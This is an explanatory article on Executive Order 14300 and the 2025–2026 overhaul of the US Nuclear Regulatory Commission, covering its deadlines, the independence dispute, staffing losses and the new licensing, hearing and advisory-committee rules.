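# Executive Order 14300 and the reform of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

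## What did the order tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", on 23 May 2025. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US civilian reactors and radioactive materials, to rewrite its regulations, decide applications faster and reorganize its staff. The rewrite was incomplete when its deadline passed on 23 November 2026. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in September that final rules would keep appearing well into 2027, as Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

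### The agency and its licenses

Congress set up the NRC to end a conflict of interest. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, more and more critics argued that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and siting were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave promotion and weapons work to what became the Department of Energy, and regulation to the NRC, which opened on 19 January 1975.

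Five commissioners head the agency. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the President picks one as chairman. Under *42 USC 5841*, each serves a five-year term and no more than three may belong to the same party.

A company that wants to build a power reactor has long had two routes to a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes both as they stood before the reform. On the older route, the company first applies for a construction permit by filing a safety analysis and an environmental assessment. NRC staff review the site, the design, the plant's likely response to accidents and the emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel of experts, then gives the commissioners its own opinion, and a three-member board holds a public hearing. Later the company submits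 its final design and applies for an operating license, which requires another staff review, another ACRS opinion and, if someone with an affected interest requests it, another hearing. Third Way, a Washington think tank, says 98 percent of operating US plants were licensed this way.

The NRC added the other route, the combined license, in 1989. This license authorizes construction, and also operation if the finished plant passes the inspections and tests specified in the license. An applicant can use a site the NRC has already approved and a design it has already certified, and opponents cannot reopen questions settled in those reviews. In March 2026 the NRC completed another framework, Part 53 of its regulations, with newer kinds of reactors in mind.

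Applicants pay for these reviews by the hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026) lists the hourly rate for fiscal year 2026 as $337, or $154 for companies developing advanced reactors. Companies that already hold licenses also pay annual fees.

### The text of the order

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Trump begins by arguing that abundant energy is a matter of national and economic security, and he names artificial intelligence and quantum computing among the energy-intensive industries that reactors could supply. He then blames the NRC for the scarcity of new plants. Section 2 sets a goal of expanding US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It also commits the country to extending the lives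 of existing plants, reopening some closed ones, and maintaining its "leading reputation for nuclear safety".

Section 3, on the agency's mission, comes closest to undoing Congress's 1974 decision to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Trump cites the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a manner that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. He concludes from this that the mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He directs the agency to consider economic and national security benefits in its licensing, in addition to safety, health and the environment. The White House went further in *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which says Congress issued a directive "to rapidly promote nuclear power". The passage of the ADVANCE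 Act that the order quotes restrains how the NRC regulates but does not tell it to promote nuclear power.

Section 4 requires the NRC to reorganize in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. The NRC must lay off staff, although some functions, including new reactor licensing, may grow. It must also form a team of at least 20 officials to draft the new regulations. The ACRS must shrink to the minimum the law allows and focus on questions that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

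Section 5 holds most of the substance. Trump orders a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and guidance, and lists ten things the revision must do:

- (a) Set fixed deadlines for every kind of application, and enforce them by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover.
- (b) Reconsider the radiation limits, including the assumption that no dose is free of risk.
- (c) Revise the agency's environmental reviews to reflect changes that Congress made in 2023 to the National Environmental Policy Act, along with the administration's energy policy.
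- (d) Create a fast path for designs that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy has tested, with NRC review confined to risks that arise from the new commercial use.
- (e) Prepare to license microreactors and modular reactors in large numbers, through standardized applications and perhaps through general licenses, which cover a whole class of users at once.
- (f) Set a high bar for demanding design changes once construction has begun.
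- (g) Lighten the inspection program for operating reactors, and the security rules, where the burden is unnecessary.
- (h) Adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".
- (i) Reconsider how long a renewed license lasts, and extend the period if the technical and safety data allow.
- (j) Streamline public hearings.

Three separate clocks run through section 5. Two of them happen to last 18 months, which makes them easy to confuse.

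| What the clock limits | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriting of the regulations | 9 months for proposed rules, 18 months for final rules | The date of the order, 23 May 2025 |
| A final decision on a new reactor | 18 months at most | The first required step in the regulatory process |
| A final decision on continued operation of an existing reactor | 12 months at most | The first required step in the regulatory process |

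The agency missed the nine-month deadline of 23 February 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, as it stood on 12 March, listed 16 rules at the proposal stage, the earliest of which came out on 3 March. Officials told a public meeting that same day that they were still on target for November, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

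The NRC may stop the clock on a reactor decision only when the applicant is at fault, and it must set shorter deadlines where a reactor type or licensing route permits. The deadlines also cover more of the process than the agency's old targets did, because the order requires a final decision, which can wait on hearings and a vote as well as the safety evaluation. As an interim step, the NRC has aligned its published schedules with the order's 12 and 18 months, but it acknowledges in its *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission* that those schedules measure only the time to a final safety evaluation. The 18 months apply to an application "to construct and operate" a reactor, which describes a combined license. On the older route, a company applies for the two permissions separately, often years apart, and the order does not specify whether each application gets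 its own 18 months.

### What an order can and cannot change

An executive order directs officials but cannot amend a statute. Trump acknowledges this in section 6, which requires the NRC to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". The same section denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company whose review takes two years cannot sue based on the order's 18-month limit. It would have to rely on a regulation or a statute.

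The President cannot simply waive the time it takes to write those regulations. The federal rulemaking law, the Administrative Procedure Act, requires the NRC to give notice of a proposed rule and let the public comment, and it allows the result to be challenged in court. One of the more than two dozen rules, on reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), took more than six months from proposal to final version. The agency proposed it on 2 April 2026, received 136 distinct comments, clarified the text in response and announced the final version on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A rule that counts as "major" must then go before Congress for 60 days before it takes effect.

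The Atomic Energy Act also limits what the rules can contain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation* quotes the Act as empowering the NRC to set standards "to protect health and safety and minimize danger to life or property". The Act also established the ACRS, so Trump could order the committee cut to its statutory minimum but could not abolish it. It requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit. The agency can shorten that hearing or conduct it in writing, but only Congress can eliminate it. The deadlines require the NRC to reach a decision, which may be a refusal. Nieh interprets them even more loosely, telling Murphy, "If it's something that has to take more time, we will take more time."

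The President has more power over the people who apply the law than over the law itself. He chooses the chairman, nominates the commissioners and, since a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, can probably dismiss them at will. But the Congressional Research Service noted in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the Court has never questioned the general procedures Congress sets for agencies.

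Much of what the order asks for was already under way when Trump signed it. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 had required the NRC to publish target schedules for its reviews and write the new framework that became Part 53. The ADVANCE Act lowered hourly fees for advanced reactors, authorized incentives to help the agency hire, and created prizes that cover the licensing costs of early applicants. By September 2026 the NRC had completed 33 of the 36 tasks it traced to that act, according to *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026). Judi Greenwald runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors and faster licensing, and in her view industry and advocates had pursued the order's priorities for years. In the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026), Nieh says the ADVANCE Act "laid the foundation" and the order was "the catalyst". The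 order went beyond both laws by adding binding limits in place of target schedules, a rewrite of nearly the whole rulebook at once, layoffs, and an open attack on the agency's radiation standards.

### Did the regulator stop reactors from being built?

To justify these changes, Trump writes that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 civilian reactors that utilities later completed. Since 1978, he writes, the NRC has authorized only a fraction of that number, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. He blames the NRC for trying to shield Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to the downsides.

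The two reactors are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024. The count is fair, but it goes by when construction was authorized, and the NRC issued operating licenses to dozens of the 133 in the 1980s. Trump also writes that the agency "has failed to license new reactors", which is hard to reconcile with his statement a few lines earlier that it authorized some that never opened.

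In January 2017 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed holders of combined licenses at six sites: Fermi, Levy, South Texas, Summer, Vogtle and Lee. Only the owners of Vogtle finished their reactors. At Summer, in South Carolina, the owners abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017 after their supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. At the other four sites the companies had permission to build but never started, because cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand had made the projects uneconomic.

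US electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil shock and far more slowly afterwards, while inflation and high interest rates made large plants very expensive to finance. Utilities were cancelling reactor orders by the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to tighten its requirements. According to an old NRC brochure, about 100 plants entered licensing but never completed it, "for various reasons".

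Trump's complaint about fees is weaker. He writes that the NRC bills by the hour and that long reviews "maximize fees". But the agency expected to raise only $189.4 million from service fees in fiscal year 2026, compared with $630.3 million from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). Since the agency sets its fees to recover a total that depends on its budget, a slow review mostly changes who pays rather than how much the agency collects. Slow reviews are still expensive for applicants, which is a good enough reason to cap the bill.

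People who blame regulation have a serious counterargument, which is that counting licenses misses most of the damage. Under the older licensing process, a utility could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives that risk as the reason for the combined license. After Three Mile Island, new requirements forced changes to plants already under construction, and delay at high interest rates multiplied the cost. A company that decides not to apply because it would face years of hourly bills doesn't appear in any statistics. Slow reviews were also avoidable. The NRC took about two years to review Kairos Power's first test reactor and 16 months to review its second, using 60 percent fewer resources the second time, as Greenwald told Congress in *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and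 Commerce* (2026). The agency finished both reviews before Trump signed the order.

So regulation very probably made reactors more expensive and less common. But the reply does not explain why companies at five sites gave up after they had received licenses. The cost of meeting the NRC's standards was part of their calculation, but Trump does not estimate how large a part, and the combined license had by then removed most of the old risk that a finished plant could not open. Only the Vogtle project was completed. Its owners applied for the combined license in 2008 and received it in 2012. Bringing both reactors into service took twelve more years and cost over $30 billion, more than double the first estimate. An 18-month limit on the review would have saved them a little over two years out of sixteen.

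## Who has directed the reform, and is the commission still independent?

The five commissioners still vote on the new rules, but Trump has changed who prepares the rules and who can block them. A Department of Energy lawyer helps steer the drafting, the White House reviews every significant rule before the public sees it, and the President can probably dismiss a commissioner who objects. The NRC is no longer independent in rulemaking the way it was for its first fifty years. Its independence in decisions on individual reactors is less clear. Some officials say outsiders now direct the agency's major decisions, but the published accounts contain no specific example of a license that an outsider forced through.

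### DOGE at the commission

Adam Blake, an investor who had founded a solar energy company, was the DOGE lead at the NRC. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes him as the link between the agency and Energy Secretary Chris Wright (not David Wright, the NRC's chairman at the time). Five federal officials told Camacho that one of Blake's main tasks was to carry out the Energy Secretary's plans for nuclear power. Two Energy Department officials said he had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

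Blake's formal position was odd. David Wright told senators in writing that the NRC had one staff member on detail from the Department of Energy, who had no supervisor at the NRC (Camacho and Behr, 2025, *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*). The NRC later refused a records request on the grounds that no DOGE staff had been detailed to it. Sludge's *DOGE operative behind nuclear safety rollbacks sat on industry backed VC board* (2026) says this reply directly contradicts the agency's own leaders. The reply may have been literally true if everyone DOGE sent was on another department's payroll. Sludge counts at least seven DOGE operatives closely involved in NRC policy by the fall of 2025.

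Seth Cohen seems to have been the most influential of the newcomers. A lawyer five years out of law school, he entered government through DOGE and became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy in November 2025. In March 2026, ProPublica reported on records of a meeting he had led at Idaho National Laboratory the previous summer. According to the records, he told Energy Department staff, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." Cohen did not respond to ProPublica's questions. The remark is good evidence that he expected the NRC to obey, but it doesn't prove that the NRC did.

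Cohen also sits on the steering committee that oversees the rewrite. The other members are Mike King, a career NRC official who became the agency's top manager in 2025, and David Taggart, the general counsel, who came from the Energy Department after working on DOGE's cuts there. The committee comments on staff work and proposes changes to the rules. So a lawyer from the department that promotes nuclear power helps direct the work of the agency that regulates it, an arrangement Congress tried to end in 1974.

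ProPublica's sources describe an episode that shows how little the newcomers understood or cared about that separation. At the NRC, Cohen handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor startup, and the agency's ethics officials warned him that he had probably broken conflict-of-interest rules. Valar was one of three reactor companies that sued the NRC in 2025 to remove their reactors from its authority. Trump's appointees then pushed for a settlement, although lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it.

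ProPublica also found two lawyers from the Executive Office of the President, Nicholas Gallagher and Sydney Volanski, on the invitation list for the NRC's regular rulemaking meetings. The White House replied that it had sent "zero lawyers" from that office to work on rulemaking, but did not explain the invitations.

### The "rubber stamp" remark

In July 2025, Camacho and Behr reported that Blake had told David Wright and senior NRC staff at a meeting to expect to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested. Their sources were three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, two of whom said Blake used that phrase. Blake and the White House did not respond, and an Energy Department spokesperson referred the reporters to Trump's order.

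David Wright confirmed the phrase when he testified to a Senate committee on 3 September, but attributed it to Cohen (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). Wright said he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC," and that the Energy Department's representatives accepted this. Someone else familiar with the meeting later told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen had only proposed that NRC staff join the Energy Department's reviews so both agencies could assess a design at the same time. The accounts also differ on whether the meeting took place in May or early June.

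Given Wright's testimony, an administration official almost certainly used the phrase, but what the official meant is less clear. Guidance that NRC staff issued in January 2026 fits the milder interpretation. It lets the agency send staff to observe a developer's work with the other departments, ask questions and give safety advice, while the NRC keeps its role as commercial regulator. Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, called the guidance a "good thing", but said the real test would come when the NRC had to judge a design that another department had already approved.

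### Changes at the top

When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made David Wright, a Republican, chairman on 21 January.

On 13 June, three weeks after Trump signed the order, the White House told Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email that his position was terminated. Hanson, a Democrat, had chaired the agency under President Biden. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson said Trump had acted "without cause" and against the law. A White House spokesperson replied that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

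David Wright's term expired on 30 June, and some of the chairman's duties passed to Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted the NRC to relax standards she considered excessive. Camacho reports that around this time she attended a White House meeting with Blake, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Sergio Gor, then the head of presidential personnel. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Gor made it clear that the Energy Secretary was in charge. The Senate confirmed David Wright for another term on 28 July, and the next day Caputo announced that she would resign once he was sworn in. She cited family reasons. Two people told Camacho that she resented being passed over for chair and was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her. Caputo did not comment, so her motives remain uncertain.

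Her departure left Wright and two Democrats, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, on the commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *David Wright officially sworn in for third term at the NRC* (2025). So Democrats held the majority for several months while the steering committee was preparing the new rules.

Trump nominated Ho Nieh on 30 July, and the Senate confirmed him by 66 votes to 32 on 19 November, according to the Breakthrough Institute (2026), a pro-nuclear research group that supported him. Nieh joined the commission on 4 December, and another Republican, Doug Weaver, joined the same month. Trump made Nieh chairman on 8 January 2026, and Wright stayed on as a commissioner. According to the NRC's *Chairman Ho K. Nieh*, Nieh worked on the agency's staff for more than 20 years, then held a senior post at the utility Southern Nuclear, and is the first commissioner to have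 been an NRC resident inspector.

### Can the President fire a commissioner?

By law, the President may remove an NRC commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Policy disagreement isn't on that list. Greenwald testified to Congress in January 2026 that firing Hanson had violated the law and precedent.

Protections like this rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump challenged it by firing an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, who sued. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled for Trump by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the core of Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning, that the FTC exercises executive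 power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

Roberts accepted that some offices fall outside the rule, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The NRC was not a party to the case, but it writes binding rules, penalizes companies that break them and issues licenses, and it is difficult to see how a court could call that anything other than executive power. If the ruling covers the NRC, Hanson's dismissal was probably lawful.

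Crowell and Marzano had already described this danger at the September 2025 hearing. Marzano said the NRC would not license a reactor that failed its safety standards, but that losing his job as a result was a "possibility". Crowell said he could be fired on any given day "for reasons unknown". The statute still sets commissioners' terms and limits how many can come from one party, but a term offers little security if the President can end it at will.

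### White House review of the rules

Trump's other route to control is Executive Order 14215, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies", from February 2025. It requires independent agencies to send their rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that has reviewed rules from ordinary departments for decades. Greenwald's testimony and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) describe how this works for the NRC:

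1. NRC staff send a draft rule to OIRA, which decides whether it is "significant". They do this before the commissioners receive it for a vote.
2. OIRA reviews a significant rule and can ask for changes. The NRC publishes the proposal only once the two have agreed on it.
3. The public comments, usually for 30 days and sometimes for 45.
4. NRC staff respond to the comments and the commissioners vote on a final version. OIRA then reviews the rule again before the NRC publishes it.

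The NRC told Camacho that the President decides if the commission and OIRA cannot agree. Earlier, at the September 2025 hearing, Wright could not say whether the White House could change the commission's rules.

Under this process, the public also no longer sees the drafts that NRC staff send to the commissioners, or how the commissioners vote on them, according to Greenwald. Outsiders who read a proposed rule therefore cannot tell which parts came from NRC engineers and which from the White House. One person privy to the discussions told Camacho that OIRA wanted "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC.

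As of 12 June 2026, NRC rules had spent an average of 66 days at OIRA, according to the alliance, though individual times varied widely. The final average will be higher because eight of the rules included are still under review.

| Rule | Days at OIRA | Status on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to credit ratings (final rule) | 277 | Still under review |
| Fusion machines (proposed rule) | 211 | Review finished |
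| Environmental reviews (proposed rule) | 84 | Still under review |
| Microreactors (proposed rule) | 56 | Review finished |
| Part 53, for advanced reactors (final rule) | 26 | Review finished |
| Reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and War (proposed rule) | 11 | Review finished |

OIRA's reviews have become faster. The completed reviews that began in 2025 took 117 to 211 days, and those that began in 2026 took 11 to 68, though this excludes the slower 2026 reviews that were still unfinished. The fusion rule is the clearest case of White House review working against the administration's own goal, because the commissioners had been ready to publish their draft in May 2025 and OIRA did not finish reviewing it until February 2026.

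The NRC missed the order's February 2026 deadline for proposals, but much of the delay must have come before OIRA's review, while the NRC was drafting. Most of the big proposals had not reached OIRA by the deadline. The environmental proposal arrived on 20 March, and the proposals on radiation and reactor licensing on 20 May.

### Losing staff

The staff doing that drafting were also leaving. The NRC had the equivalent of about 2,800 full-time staff at the start of 2025. In May 2026, Crowell told senators that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That is a net loss of about 16 percent.

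Some departures were normal, but people left about twice as fast after Trump took office as in fiscal year 2023, for which Greenwald's testimony gives 199 departures. Hiring fell even more sharply from the 281 people the agency recruited that year. ProPublica found that the losses were especially heavy among people with at least ten years' experience and in the teams responsible for reactor and materials safety. Camacho reports that about a third of those who had left by February 2026 took buyouts that DOGE had arranged across the government, and that the rest resigned or were fired.

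The officials who have left their posts include Mirela Gavrilas, the NRC's top manager, and Brooke Poole Clark, its general counsel. Their successors now sit on the steering committee. Camacho says the agency fired Gavrilas, but ProPublica says she retired after being shut out of decisions.

In its own account of the reform's first year, the NRC (2026) says it reorganized to match its resources to new technologies and is now "built for speed without sacrificing safety". The Government Accountability Office (2026), which audits agencies for Congress, is less confident about the staffing. It reported in July that the NRC had not implemented any of the nine priority recommendations the GAO had made in May 2025. One area it singled out was having enough knowledgeable people to review licenses. In September, the GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the agency to assess its workforce needs better, because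 the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

The shortage has already affected public proceedings. ProPublica reported that NRC lawyers withdrew from a licensing hearing because of "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in more than 20 years.

### The argument over independence

The administration's best argument is that the NRC should be accountable to the President because voters don't elect its commissioners. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration also make safety rules, and the President can fire their heads at will. People who think the NRC has obstructed nuclear power see no reason to give it special protection. Brett Rampal of Veriten, an energy investment and strategy firm, told ProPublica that the agency had been "frozen in time" and that this was a good moment to thaw it.

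Nieh defends the reform and does not concede that the agency has lost its autonomy. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June 2026 (Acharya, 2026). He argued that the NRC could share the administration's wish for faster licensing without compromising safety. Wright had likewise told senators that he would stand by his decisions regardless of outside pressure, and that OIRA had worked "pretty seamlessly" with the agency.

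Greenwald replies that nuclear rules differ from most others. They require expertise that OIRA has never had to build, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Companies also plan reactors over decades, so rules that change with each president discourage investment. She adds that foreign buyers treat an NRC license as a seal of approval and would value it less if they thought politicians had influenced it.

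The Energy Department's role is much harder to defend than presidential control, which might be tolerable on its own. The department exists partly to promote the industry, and the United States has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted after the Chernobyl accident that requires "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Allison Macfarlane, another NRC chair from the Obama years, told Camacho that an agency is not independent when other agencies or the White House tell it how to do its job. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction.

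Former officials who favor deregulation have made similar complaints. Scott Morris, who spent more than 32 years at the NRC and retired as its second-highest career manager, voted for Trump twice and broadly supports the expansion of nuclear power. He told ProPublica that placing political operatives where they could influence decisions was "a dangerous proposition". Burns objects mainly to the secrecy of OIRA review. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear safety, also objects to the secrecy because the public can't know how much political influence there has been when the intermediate steps are hidden.

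Crowell was more hopeful in September 2025, saying that the government's shared goals gave him "measured confidence" that the agency could stay near the top of a "slippery slope". Industry has mostly welcomed the results. Scott Nolan, chief executive of the nuclear fuel startup General Matter, praised the NRC as constructive but also said that safe growth depends on "a strong, well-functioning regulator".

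On 16 June 2026, Greenwald's alliance asked the commissioners to discuss the whole set of new rules at a public meeting. Nieh (2026) replied a month later that the commission had planned such a meeting but had decided to rely on separate staff-led meetings for each rule. He pointed out that the NRC was publishing the proposals with supporting documents and inviting comments. Staff-led meetings help people understand a proposal, but staff cannot answer for the commissioners, the only people at the agency whom the Senate has confirmed to make these decisions.

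In September, two senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, sought more information. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they gave Nieh 15 days to explain who had developed, reviewed and approved the 27 rules. They also asked for the commissioners' vote sheets, any formal objections from staff, and management's replies. Those documents would show whether the agency's experts had opposed a change and been overruled.

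## Which rules have changed, and are reactors being licensed faster?

The NRC now reviews reactor applications much faster than it used to, but little of the improvement can be due to the new rules, because most were unfinished or had barely taken effect when the agency issued its latest permits. The completed rules mainly change procedures and fees. The largest proposals, which cover reactor licensing, microreactors, security and environmental review, are due to become final in early 2027.

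### The missed deadline

In March 2026 David Curtis, a senior manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told a public meeting that 18 months had been enough time for the rewrite, the American Nuclear Society reported. The schedule was already tight, with the NRC planning to propose its environmental rule on 9 April and its main reactor licensing rule on 20 April. Both proposals were delayed until July, partly because of White House review.

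By 1 September the agency no longer planned to meet the 23 November deadline. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) attributes 28 rules to the order, and 15 of them had planned completion dates after the deadline. The last, a minor rule on federal financial assistance, was due in October 2027. Among the major rules, the environmental rule had slipped furthest. Its planned completion date was 24 June 2026 in the Alliance's December 2025 edition, but 8 February 2027 nine months later.

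The delay leaves no gap in regulation, because the old rules stay in force until new ones replace them. August (2026) points out in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and will chair the committees that oversee the NRC from January. Because of the delay, they will be able to question Nieh about the remaining rules as he issues them, but overturning one would take Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

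The table gives the main rules. The dates in 2027 are those the NRC was planning on 1 September, except for the ACRS rule.

| Rule | Proposed | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory hearings | No separate proposal listed | 15 April 2026 |
| Fees | 12 March 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and War | 2 April 2026 | Announced 22 October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | 3 March 2026 | Announced 30 October 2026 |
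| Functions of the ACRS | 17 November 2026 | Direct final rule, due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Security | 26 June 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Microreactors | 1 May 2026 | Planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental review | 7 July 2026 | Planned for 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 15 July 2026 | Planned for 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 16 July 2026 | Planned for 26 February 2027 |

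Work on several of these rules began before the order. The foreign ownership rule, which took effect in June, has a docket number from 2024 and follows from the ADVANCE Act. A rule on low-level radioactive waste has a docket number from 2011.

The alliance's list omits Part 53, which the NRC published on 30 March 2026, because the rule stems from the 2019 modernization act. The older regulations were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. Under Part 53, a developer of any kind of reactor identifies the accidents and other events that the plant must withstand, defines what each safety feature has to do in them, and shows that it can do so. The evidence can come from analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. Nobody had applied under Part 53 by mid-November, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026).

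### Fees and test data

The order directed the NRC to enforce its deadlines by capping hourly fees, and the new fee rule took effect on 17 August. The proposed version included fixed caps on service fees. An applicant pays nothing for hours beyond the cap, which gives the agency a reason to finish on time. Companies that already hold licenses would probably cover the cost of an overrun through their annual fees.

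The October rule on reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and War is more cautious than the order, which called for the NRC to look only at new risks. NRC regulations already gave developers of novel designs two ways to show that their safety features work, and the NRC has added a third, citing the authorization from either department. An applicant who does so must identify which NRC requirements the earlier authorization satisfies and account for any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

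This is very different from the "rubber stamp" that an administration official reportedly had in mind. Newsroom America quotes Nieh as saying that "high-quality applications" will help the agency review designs more efficiently, which puts much of the burden on developers. A small test reactor on a remote federal site may differ from its commercial successor in power, fuel use and distance from the nearest town. If the differences are large, the earlier authorization will not save much work.

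### Hearings

The Atomic Energy Act long required a hearing for every construction permit, even if nobody opposed the project. In these "mandatory" hearings, the commissioners questioned their own staff and the applicant. In 2024, under President Biden, the NRC simplified the hearings for power reactors by replacing oral presentations with written material. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) went further and cited the order's instruction to streamline hearings.

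Contested hearings matter more to opponents, because they are the public's main chance to challenge an application with evidence. The new rule sorts them into three tracks (standard, focused and expedited) by the complexity of the application. The agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Each hearing notice must include a target completion date.

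The most important change is that hearings now start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a "contention" (a specific objection that qualifies for a hearing), instead of after NRC staff finish their technical review. This could save months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's final safety evaluation, which is often the best source of evidence about a design's weak points. NRC staff will also have to prepare for hearings while they are still reviewing the application, and agency lawyers have already withdrawn from one hearing for lack of resources.

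Nieh says the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient." The rule does not change the licensing standards, and years of litigation over a narrow point are hard to defend. Whether the public can still participate in practice will depend on how readily the agency lets opponents amend their objections when new information appears.

Opponents generally have 60 days to challenge a final rule in a federal appeals court. For the two rules announced in October, the deadline falls in late December or early January. Opponents cannot challenge the big proposals until the NRC makes them final.

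### The independent safety committee

The ACRS rule, published on 17 November, takes the committee out of work that the law does not require it to do. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* quotes its statutory duty, which is to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. Over the years the NRC's own regulations had added other tasks. Gayed, an investment writer who strongly favors the change, describes what the rule does with them:

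- The committee will no longer automatically review license renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. The commissioners can still ask for its advice on an unusual one.
- Its reports on applications must concentrate on safety-significant parts of the reactor. Security, emergency planning beyond the site and routine radiation protection are out of bounds.
- It will need the commissioners' approval to begin a general safety study on its own initiative. Under the old rules it could do so freely, and the agency had 90 days to respond to its recommendations for new regulations.
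- For factory-built reactors, it will review the design when the manufacturer seeks a license, and later applications to install that design will not reopen settled questions.

The NRC estimates reported by Gayed suggest that the committee, which he calls a bottleneck for renewals, was only a small one. Ending the automatic reviews would save 87.5 hours of work and $23,000 in travel per renewal. At the agency's standard rate of $337 an hour, that work costs about $29,500, which is very little for a power plant. The delay may matter more, since a renewal had to wait for a committee meeting. Ending the committee's reviews of the NRC's safety research, which take place every three years, would save far more work (73,100 hours), but those reviews do not hold up any license.

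The limit on self-initiated studies is the most worrying part. An independent committee is most useful when it raises a problem the agency has overlooked or would rather ignore, and under the new rule it must first get the agency's permission.

Greg Halnon, who chairs the committee, supports the rule and called it "reflective of our mission" in the NRC's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC would be unlikely to quote a dissenting member in its own press release, so his endorsement doesn't show what the other members think.

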